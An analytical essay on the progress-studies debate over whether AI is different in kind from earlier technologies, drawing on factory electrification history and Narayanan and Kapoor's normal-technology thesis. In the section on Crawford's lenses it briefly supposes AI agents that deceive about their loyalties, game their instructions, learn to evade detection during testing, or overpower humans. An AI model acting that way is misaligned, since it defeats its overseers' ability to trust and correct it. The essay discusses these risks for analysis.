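# Is AI Different in Kind from Earlier Technologies? The Debate among Progress Writers

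## What progress writers are asking when they ask whether AI is different

Progress studies is a movement of people who study why science, technology and the economy advance, and who want them to advance faster. Its members include economists, company founders, bloggers and policy analysts. They agree about a great deal, including the need for cheaper energy, more housing and better-run research, but they disagree about artificial intelligence. Some put AI in the same class as electricity, printing and the steam engine, which upset many lives but left people richer and still in charge. Others admire those inventions just as much but think AI is different in kind, because it can act on its own, might take over the work of inventing, or might improve itself.

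The movement got its name in July 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published *We Need a New Science of Progress* in *The Atlantic*. By progress they meant the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They argued that nobody studied this as a whole. Anyone who wanted to know how to pick and train talented students had to search through psychometrics, sociology, anthropology, education research and sports statistics, whose specialists did not necessarily go to the same conferences. Cowen and Collison wanted a field closer to medicine than to biology, which would try to speed up progress as well as understand it. To show why small differences in the rate of progress matter, they calculated that if living standards improve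 by 1 percent a year, children grow up to be 35 percent better off than their parents, while at 3 percent they end up about two and a half times as well off.

A worry about stagnation lay behind the essay. In his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*, Cowen had described the United States as stuck on a "technological plateau", a phrase Jon Baskin quotes in an interview with him for *The Point*. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the usual account in *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, his Astral Codex Ten report on the movement's first conference, in 2024. Productivity grew fast for much of the early twentieth century, then slowed around 1970 for reasons nobody has established. If it had kept its earlier pace, people would be about twice as rich today. Computers kept improving, while physical goods changed much less. Alexander adds that part of the apparent break may be measurement error,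 since inflation also began to behave differently in the early 1970s. People who came together because they thought progress was too slow now have to judge a technology that critics fear will bring too much change.

Progress writers are an odd coalition. Jason Crawford, who founded the organisation The Roots of Progress, listed its parts in a 2024 exchange with Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine (Collier and Crawford, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*). They include libertarians who see a moral duty to make the economy grow, "supply-side progressives" on the left, people on the right who want more "American dynamism", housing campaigners, reformers of research funding, and environmentalists who want to solve environmental problems with more technology. AI safety also has a place, and the programme for the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress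 Conference 2026* put it in the same track as pandemic preparedness and secure supply chains.

### What a general-purpose technology is

Economists call inventions on the scale of steam and electricity general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, gave such a technology three properties. Many sectors of the economy use it as an input. It has room to keep improving. It also has "innovational complementarities", meaning that when the technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive. For instance, a better electric motor makes it worthwhile to design a new machine tool around it, and the new tool gives the motor's maker a reason to improve the motor again.

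In the gloomier, less often quoted half of their paper, they argue that the loop between maker and user tends to run too slowly. The motor's maker does not collect most of the gains that toolmakers get from a better motor, so it spends too little on improving the motor. The toolmakers cannot foresee what the next motor will do, so they hold back on improving their tools. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that both sides will innovate too little and too late if they deal with each other only as buyer and seller.

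AI easily fits this definition, but the category is broad. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering as historical examples, alongside the steam engine and the internet. If the category can include a way of organizing workers and an academic discipline, AI can belong to it and still be different in kind from the steam engine.

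### Three meanings of "different"

Writers on both sides say that AI is or isn't "different" and mean at least three things by it.

The simplest question is whether AI will have a larger effect than electricity had, as electricity had a larger effect than the telegraph. Economists usually measure this in growth, and forecasts vary widely. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reproduces a chart in which almost all economists expect AI to have an effect on growth of less than 3 percent a year, while people inside the AI industry expect far more, in some cases as much as 30 percent. Cowen agrees with the economists. He expects human bottlenecks to limit AI to raising growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent, according to a description of one of his talks in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits think it will*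 (2026). An economy doubles in 35 years at 2 percent growth, in 28 years at 2.5 percent, and in under three years at 30 percent. Crawford's suggestion that AI may open a new age of production, as farming and industry did, is also a claim about size, at least on its face.

AI is different in kind from earlier technologies if it takes from people any of three roles: deciding what a technology is used for, inventing new technology, or improving what exists. The steam engine took over work that muscles had done, but people still decided what it should drive, invented the next engine, and made all the small improvements in between. A difference in kind does not depend on the size of the effect. Electricity changed almost every home and factory but took away none of the three roles. An AI that did original research unaided, but only in a field where results come slowly to everyone, would be different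 in kind and have a modest effect on growth.

Another claim is that AI is so unlike anything before it that history is a poor guide. In February 2026 the commentator Matthew Yglesias said he had writer's block because he found it hard to write good articles without knowing whether everything was about to change. The economic historian Brad DeLong disagreed. He allowed that AI will matter more than Bitcoin and has more honest people working on it, but in both cases he saw no evidence that society was about to change quickly and completely (DeLong (2026), *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession that A.I. Progress Is Giving Him Writer's Block*). A difference in kind would not by itself make history a poor guide, though people often assume it would. Even if AI systems differ from earlier technologies because they act as agents, we can learn a lot from the history of other agents, from dishonest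 stewards to mercenary armies.

### The claims and the opposing view

Those who think AI is different in kind make three separate claims. A person can hold any one of them without the others.

The first claim is that AI, unlike a lathe, is an agent, meaning that it has a goal and plans, acts, checks the result and tries again with little human direction. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, calls AI systems "creatures" in *Import AI 431* (2025). He warns that people who mistake them for something inanimate, like a pile of clothes on a chair, are sure to lose. According to ForkLog, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and otherwise favors fast progress, calls AI "a new kind of mind". This claim implies that people lose the role of making decisions.

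To call AI an inventor is to claim that it can have new ideas itself. Microscopes and computers made researchers more productive, but the researchers still had the ideas. If AI can have them, the supply of inventors no longer depends on how many clever people a society can raise and train. Economists have begun to put this into their models. In a model by Jones and Tonetti (2026), which Asterisk describes, AI performs a growing share of the tasks people do in the economy, including coming up with new ideas.

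Self-improvement, usually called recursive self-improvement, is a special case of invention in which a model helps to build a better model, which is then better at building the next. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) writes that those who doubt that AI is normal think this step would set off an unprecedented disruption. He observes that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets. He reports that Clark gives a 60 percent chance of AI reaching this threshold by 2028.

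The opposing view is that AI is a general-purpose technology and will follow the same pattern as earlier ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it "normal technology", meaning that it remains a tool under human control and that its effects will spread only as fast as people and institutions can change what they do. They do not mean that it is unimportant. Bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a dangerous early period before regulation catches up would all fit the pattern of earlier technologies.

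### Crawford's four lenses

People who hold these positions predict what AI will do by comparing it with a group of past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Crawford laid out four reference classes in his blog essay *Four lenses on AI risks* and proposed that people who disagree about AI risk may really disagree about which of the four they find plausible.

Seen as software, AI will have bugs, because all software does. It will have more than most because developers train it instead of designing its inner workings line by line, and so they understand it poorly. Testing will find some of the bugs, but others will show up only once the system is in use, which matters a great deal if it runs vehicles or power plants.

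AI can be seen as a complex system, like the financial system. In both, the parts interact in ways nobody can fully follow, small causes can have large effects, and the whole can look stable until shortly before it collapses.

As an agent with interests of its own, AI raises what economists call the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to pursue your aims instead of their own. The agent may lie about whose side it is on, like a demagogue who claims to speak for the people while seeking power. Or it may follow its instructions to the letter but defeat their purpose, like an employee who pursues a bonus at the company's expense. Rules do not fully solve this, because some agents learn to avoid getting caught instead of following them. Crawford, writing before AI agents were in use, said that the chatbots and image generators of the time did not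 pursue goals on their own, but that systems that did would inevitably come. At a minimum, he said, people should give AI no more power or freedom than they would give a human, and no less scrutiny.

The last lens views AI as an advanced culture or species, compared with humans as Western empires were with the societies they overran, or early humans with other animals. The weaker party could at best assimilate or live like a well-kept pet, and at worst be enslaved or go extinct, possibly through neglect. Crawford treats this as an extreme principal–agent problem, in which the agent is far more powerful than the person it is supposed to serve.

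The important distinction among these comparisons is between a complex system and an agent. Software and financial systems fail, sometimes terribly, but they have no interests of their own, so someone who believes AI is a normal technology can accept both comparisons without conceding anything. An agent with its own interests has no precedent in the history of technology, but people have some experience using institutions to restrain such agents. Crawford mentions law enforcement, reputation, and checks and balances. These work because no single person is much stronger than everyone else together, which would not hold if AI were like an advanced culture or species. History has precedents for that case too, but the weaker side fared badly in them.

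The class a person starts from matters a good deal, because argument does not seem to change people's views much afterwards. Asterisk's essay, by a sceptic who had debated the question in the magazine in 2023, reviews the evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. Participants then read one another's reasoning and could earn rewards for correctly predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the experts' was still 25 percent. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposed views each spent between 20 and 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction.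 Their forecasts did not converge either.

The essay's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so people sensibly stay near their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. In the Jones and Tonetti model, for example, growth exceeds 20 percent under some assumptions and continues as usual under others. This explanation seems right as far as it goes, and a starting belief of that sort is more or less the same thing as a reference class. But the tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared. It measured how hard it is to change minds by argument, and it provides little evidence about who was right or how people would respond to seeing new systems.

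### Crawford and Collier on caution

In the 2024 exchange in *Asterisk*, two well-disposed people ran into this problem. Collier spoke for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, often with numbers, how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. Crawford, who spoke for progress, said that AI, "like any new technology, creates risk", and that people should identify the risk and reduce it. He wanted thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them. He did not want a new agency to approve models before release, or licences for computer chips and training runs.

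This is almost exactly the approach his own software lens implies: testing for the bugs you can find, then watching for those that appear only in use. His historical model was Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical components and building materials in the late nineteenth century and, by his account, made the dramatic fall in fires possible. That is a good precedent for a product that can't detect when it is being tested. His other essay raises the question of whether it also suits an agent that might learn not to get caught, but this exchange doesn't address it.

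Crawford also distrusted numerical estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom). He said progress writers are more likely to invoke Knightian uncertainty. The term, named after the economist Frank Knight, describes situations with too many unknowns for anyone to assign odds.

Collier partly agreed. She thought p(doom) a muddled concept that gives a false sense of rigour, because one person uses it to mean human extinction while another means a future in which AI keeps humans on Earth as if in a nature reserve. But she did not accept that the matter was unknowable. Most arguments for worry, she replied, are based on specific observations about existing technologies and how those might perform over the next few years or decades. Pleading Knightian uncertainty means saying that nobody can tell whether the world is heading for a singularity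 or for centuries of business as usual. Someone could respectably argue that the case against doom is overwhelming, but that is a factual claim, and they would have to defend it with evidence.

Collier has the stronger argument here. Calling AI "like any new technology" is also a forecast, and if nobody can say what AI will do, nobody can say that it will do what new technologies generally do. Crawford could reply that he means it as a default for policy, to keep until somebody shows a reason to drop it. He also had a good example of forecasting gone wrong, an old essay Collier had mentioned in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that humanity might need to build advanced AI *faster*, as protection against self-replicating nanotechnology. Bostrom is a careful thinker, yet his ranking of the two dangers looks strange a couple of decades later. That ought to lower everyone's confidence,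 including that of people who expect nothing unusual.

Collier also passed on a question that she hears from people who work on AI safety, and that she thought might have come from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Would the principles behind caution about AI also have justified delaying the printing press or the Industrial Revolution? Hardly anyone in either movement wishes that Gutenberg had waited, so a principle that would have delayed the press forbids too much. Someone who would delay AI but not the press has to name something that AI has and the press lacked. Large and unpredictable consequences don't distinguish the two, because printing had them as well. The natural candidates are the three claims about agency, invention and self-improvement, since a press does not choose what to print, write the book or design a better press.

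Crawford did not address the question. Collier gave an example that counts against her own side. In the 1970s, reasonable fears about nuclear weapons led the United States to overregulate nuclear power. She called this a terrible mistake and said she could easily see people who worry about AI repeating it.

### Mowshowitz's dial

Fear of that kind of spillover is one reason the debate is heated. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI and its risks, described the fear in *The Dial of Progress* (2023). He wanted to understand why Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, both of whom he respects, had answered warnings about extinction with arguments he found bizarrely poor. He guessed that they believe public debate cannot handle nuance, and that society has a single dial for progress, covering housing, energy, medicine and AI together. On this view, anyone who talks about the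 dangers of AI turns the whole dial down, whatever they intend, so the right response is to push the other way. Mowshowitz compared this to the Covid pandemic, when most of the argument was between people who always wanted more restrictions and people who wanted to return to normal. Even then, he notes, some nuance got through, on masks and on the difference between indoors and outdoors, because some people kept pressing for it.

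Mowshowitz thinks the single dial is partly real. He says that within any practical range he would turn it up as far as it goes, AI included, even though he thinks AI might kill everyone. He argues that a richer and calmer society would make better decisions about AI and everything else. He would prefer two dials, one for AI capabilities and one for the rest. If houses, solar panels and ports were going up everywhere, people would feel less need to bet on AI as the last source of growth, and would find it easier to accept some caution there. He proposes that people who fear AI campaign harder for housing, energy and immigration, and that in exchange progress enthusiasts stop dismissing the extinction argument in public.

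Crawford, in the exchange with Collier, also rejects the idea that technology can only be sped up or slowed down as a whole. He thinks people can and should steer which technologies they create, but he objects that when nobody works out the details field by field, talk of steering soon turns into general calls to slow down or stop. He and Collier are closer than their reputations suggest, and they differ mostly over whether anyone can make an exception for AI and keep it narrow.

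Mowshowitz's exception for AI does not by itself make AI unique. He would also hold back chemical weapons and research that makes viruses more dangerous, while building everything else. Those are ordinary technologies in the sense that people decide when to use them. One can therefore single out AI only because it is very dangerous, without believing that it is different in kind. But the danger that worries Mowshowitz most, replacement by machines that do not share human values, is hard to describe without some version of the agent claim.

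Many people in the movement seem torn about AI. At the 2024 conference, Alexander found that most of those he talked to were worried about AI safety but still, awkwardly, in favour of AI, out of what he called a generic loyalty to progress. Two years later the argument had spread to the neighbouring abundance movement, a mostly centre-left group that wants government to make it easier to build. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism. This again treats support for progress as a single dial, which cannot be right for everyone who wants limits on AI, since Mowshowitz wants more houses, more solar power, more trade and faster science but is still afraid of AI.

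## Factory electrification and the view of AI as a normal technology

In their essay on AI as a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. American manufacturers could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but their productivity did not rise much until the 1920s. If AI follows the same course, people may have very capable models for decades before the economy changes much.

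The economic historian Paul David made this history famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a dynamo being an electric generator. Economists were puzzled that the slowdown in American productivity had not ended, even though firms had been buying computers for years. David replied that electricity had also taken decades to raise productivity. For the engineering, he could draw on Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), a history of factory electrification based on what engineers and factory owners wrote at the time.

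### From one engine to a motor for every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine drove all the machines by turning iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, and more belts ran up through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. Managers had to line the machines up in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and when the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped throughout the room and sometimes throughout the factory.

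Thomas Edison built power stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and motors were driving factory machinery about two years later, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* At first owners mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found the motors in the basement, near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. As Devine explains, owners already knew the faults of shafts and belts, and a motor let them improve the system by changing only the power source.

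In the 1890s some firms began to sort their machines into groups and give each group its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning almost exactly a mile of shafting. A foreman could stop one group while the others ran. Firms that switched to this "group drive" typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel for power made up only about half a percent to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so the fuel saving came to less than 1 percent of the total, and an owner whose steam plant still worked had little reason to replace it.

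The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor, and had little to do with saving fuel. Without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled only a short distance between them. Cranes could move where the belts had been. Roofs no longer had to carry tons of steel, which made buildings cheaper, and factories could spread out on one floor. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, collected reports from manufacturers and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old system.

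Anyone who read the engineering journals in 1901 could therefore have known what electricity was good for, but the change took most of another three decades. By Devine's figures, electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899 and 25 percent in 1909. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

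Faster productivity growth came late and suddenly. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about thirty years, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions in a few trades.

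### Why the gains took forty years

Factories electrified slowly partly because people were slow to see what the new machines could do, which is the moral often drawn from this history. David and Wright put more weight on the fact that the old factories still worked. An owner would have lost money by scrapping a sound building full of shafts, so unit drive had to wait until firms were building new plants, which they did in large numbers in the 1920s. Electricity from power stations also stayed expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional utilities were able to lower the price, partly because state regulators had largely taken over from town governments.

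In the same years, the First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers now wanted more output from each worker, and the new layouts made this possible. They also wanted workers who could follow written instructions and adapt to repeated changes in routine, and American high schools had just begun to produce many of them.

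Britain started electrifying its factories later than the United States, built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and had caught up in factory electrification by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright explain that a latecomer can copy what the pioneer had to learn by trial and error. So the United States took forty years partly because it went first. Despite this rapid catch-up, British manufacturing gained much less from electric motors than American manufacturing did, with productivity growth rising from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suspect that schooling and training were part of the reason, because the old apprenticeships were in decline and Britain had done little to replace them.

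Only some of these causes of delay apply to AI. A law firm can start using AI with a monthly subscription, without abandoning its building. But it may well have to change how it trains junior lawyers and what it charges for, much as factory owners had to change whom they hired.

David was wary of using the analogy for prediction. He and Wright thought it fair to tell people in the 1990s that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. But they did not think anyone could infer that productivity was bound to surge, let alone when, because this depended on business and political decisions that nobody had made yet. The same caution applies to claims that AI will take forty years because electricity did.

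### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They mean the title as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society, and they argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

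*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into usable products, such as a program that helps write code. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, laws and habits adapt to it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list what slows each stage.

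Herding slows invention because researchers crowd into the methods that look most promising and may miss the next one. Innovation is slow because it takes time to turn a model that can do something into a product that does it reliably. Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Adoption is slow because people need time to learn how to use the product. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. At the last stage, organisations and laws have to change, and Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories.

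The stages also affect one another. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from text on the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads and could gather it only as fast as safety allowed. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a blog essay on the assumptions behind slow forecasts, asks whether human-level AI is impossible to develop in isolation from the real world. If so, lab work alone will not produce better models, because improving them will require putting them to use, which is slow.

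### The sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known example of the gap between testing and use is a model meant to give early warning of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Patients do better if doctors treat sepsis early. Epic, whose medical record software serves more than half of American patients, sold the model. When University of Michigan researchers tried it on patients at their own hospital, it missed 67 percent of those who developed sepsis and raised alarms about thousands who did not, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently.

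Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to one of the model's inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This meant the model could do well in Epic's own tests by picking up on cases where a doctor already suspected sepsis. A later study supports this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received treatment or tests.

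This is good evidence that a model can test well and fail on the ward, but poor evidence that safety concerns slow adoption. The Michigan researchers did their study because nobody had published an independent test of a tool that hospitals were already using. Hospitals should have set their own speed limit in this case, and they did not. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they say many limits on AI are, and *should be*, outside the AI system. But limits that people have to choose are less dependable than limits that come from human nature, and a forecast that relies on chosen limits is partly a forecast that people will act sensibly.

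### Who decides, and whether superintelligence makes sense

Narayanan and Kapoor reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". They are arguing against technological determinism, the idea that a technology has its own logic and society can only adjust to it. They don't deny that AI systems plan and act, and they accept that AI will take over a great many tasks. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI, by specifying what it should do and checking what it did. But they think people and organisations will still decide where to use AI and how much to let it do.

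Narayanan and Kapoor also regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They reject the usual picture of a single scale of intelligence, with future machines far above humans and humans above mice, because they think intelligence is not one quantity. They argue that what matters for the world is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that humans have this power because they use tools, including AI. They think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

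A 2026 blog essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that this claim is true only by definition, because it counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in the humans who use it. The critic's example is chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov championed human-computer teams and maintained for years that they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By the critic's account, the human stopped contributing anything around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but say that chess rewards speed of calculation, which few other tasks do. They argue that in many fields trained people already do about as well as possible, because chance determines the rest of the outcome. The critic answers with the prediction of protein structures, where human methods had levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached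 about 90 percent.

The critic has the stronger argument. One can define superintelligence by comparing AI with the best humans in each field, which does not require a single scale. Similarly, one athlete can be better than another at every decathlon event without there being one true measure of athletic ability. The point about power is harder to dismiss, since even a system that outthinks everybody needs money, materials and permission to do much in the world. That perhaps makes superintelligence less alarming than its name suggests, but the concept is still coherent.

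### What would show them wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not be able to forecast geopolitical events such as elections much better than trained people can, especially if the people work in teams and have simple software. The second is that AI will also not be able to do much better than trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says both predictions are already false or soon will be.

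These predictions concern how good AI can get. The main thesis, about how fast its effects will spread, is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay later in 2025 in their newsletter, which they had renamed *AI as Normal Technology*. In it, they say they expect slow effects even if models keep improving rapidly. Many readers had become more sympathetic to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had misunderstood the thesis, and that a breakthrough the next day should not count against it either. Their position is consistent, but it means that almost no news about AI models can count for or against the thesis.

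Evidence against the thesis would have to come from the stages after invention. The thesis would be wrong if hospitals, courts and large companies reorganised themselves within a year or two simply because a better model had come out, or if AI caused a jump in national productivity like the one in the 1920s within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about everything, because the parts of their account of how technology affects society depend on one another.

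### Adoption at the end of 2026

Four years after ChatGPT's release, a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen.

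The percentages that make AI look far ahead of the electric motor, which took about 26 years to reach 25 percent, measure different things. The motor figure is a share of all the power that drove machines, while the Census figure is a share of firms and counts a firm whether it uses AI for one task or a thousand. Electrification would have looked much quicker if census takers in 1895 had counted every factory with at least one motor. A share of working hours would be a fairer match, and the estimate for August 2024, 0.5 to 3.5 percent, puts AI roughly where motors stood at the turn of the century. That share has surely risen since, though the late-2026 surveys count users rather than hours.

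Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concludes instead in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history. It notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that comparison worthless. They argue that a social network is of little use until your friends join, that Netflix started with few films and required a subscription, and that two months is enough time for the curious to try something but not to change how they work. They added that a year later ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users, to 200 million. That part of their argument has weakened since, as OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

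Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion has held up better. A company can now offer a new capability to a billion people in an afternoon, which no motor maker could do, but according to Gallup, most workers who use AI don't use it every day. The flat figure for profits also fits the history of electrification fairly well. Firms may be doing what the owners of the Taftville mill did when they put a new motor in the basement and kept the old shafts. Alternatively, if rival firms all adopt AI at once, competition may pass the gains to customers and leave profits where they were. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI is contributing to arms races of this kind in law and scientific research.

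These numbers are evidence against predictions of an upheaval by now. Kapoor and Narayanan, in a May 2026 issue of *AI as Normal Technology*, mention Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had warned of an imminent "bloodbath" in white-collar jobs. They also note that Thompson, who rejects their view of AI's dangers, agrees with them that the economy has so far behaved as it would with any general-purpose technology. But people who expect AI to transform the world suddenly, once it can improve itself, also expect ordinary-looking statistics until then, so the 2026 figure of a quarter of firms is not evidence for or against their forecast.

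### Whether AI can install itself

The main objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI can do part of the work of its own adoption. Electric motors could run a factory's machines, but people had to redesign the layout, write new work routines, teach them to the staff and persuade the owner to pay for the changes. Most of that work is thinking and talking, and AI can do a good deal of both.

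*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues from the premise that every earlier technology complemented human thought, while AI emulates it. It also gives an example from the innovation stage. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that social media companies still surround their recommendation models with about a million lines of code that programmers had to write by hand. The paper says that a year later some companies were writing very little code by hand, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had written about 90 percent of itself. If much of the work of turning a model into a product is writing software, a model that writes software reduces that work.

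Narayanan and Kapoor's own guide contains another example, although they use it for a different purpose. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users were using one on any given day. They reasonably cite this as a sign of how slowly people change their habits. Then GPT-5 began to choose the model for the user, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically. One product release removed the apparent learning curve, because the software now made the choice that people had been slow to learn to make.

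The reply is that much of what slows adoption is not work that a more intelligent person or machine could finish sooner. A doctor who relies on a bad diagnosis may face a malpractice suit, and a company that makes a medical device needs a regulator's approval. Air traffic control in the United States still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon improves itself into superintelligence, was surprised that the 2025 essay barely mentioned self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor gave him the same answer, that an AI system can improve its own design but cannot remove outside obstacles by doing so.

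Cowen has made much the same point. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses a version of it from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which Cowen had recommended to his readers. Citadel argues that commentators see AI speeding up its own improvement and wrongly assume that its use in the economy will speed up in the same way. The "Schumpeterian displacement" in the blog's title is a difficulty for this argument. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described how new firms drive out old ones, and when that happens the old ones never have to adapt. Electrification went partly this way, since the best layouts appeared in new plants while some old ones kept their shafts for decades. One shoe factory in Maine was still using them in 1962. A new factory is expensive and takes years to build, but a new firm that sells software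 or advice needs much less money and time, so displacement could go faster this time.

Both sides are right about different parts of the economy. In fields such as software, where the main obstacle to change is the amount of work, AI can do much of it. New firms still have to wait, just as old ones do, where the obstacle is permission, liability or the time a trial takes. The Census figures fit this division, with computing and publishing firms far ahead of the average in AI use, although such firms also tend to try new software first. Predicting how fast AI will change the whole economy requires knowing how much of it each kind of obstacle holds back, which can't be learned from the history of the electric motor.

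A reader can accept Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about slow diffusion and still worry about misuse. In their reply to Thompson, they say that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for calm about misuse therefore depends on other things, mainly whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers and how well society can absorb an attack.

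### The missing quadrant

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani as they announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions on a two-by-two chart by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society (the vertical axis) and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects (the horizontal axis).

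People in the top left take AI's power seriously but the bottlenecks lightly. They include many heads of AI companies, some of whom expect a century of progress within a few years. They also include some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think the main way to keep society safe is to slow the development of models. People in the bottom right understand the bottlenecks very well and want to keep them. They treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit in, as in the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, an example Kapoor and colleagues give. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people are in the top right, taking both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously, and want more people there.

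Kapoor and colleagues keep the core of the 2025 essay. They still call AI a general-purpose technology, expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than progress in the models, and want society to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm from many directions. They are now more critical of institutions, which they describe as a source of stability that badly needs reform. Self-improvement, which the 2025 essay hardly discussed, now comes first on their research agenda, although their early tests suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research. The four theses that sum up their outlook do not repeat the claim that superintelligence is incoherent.

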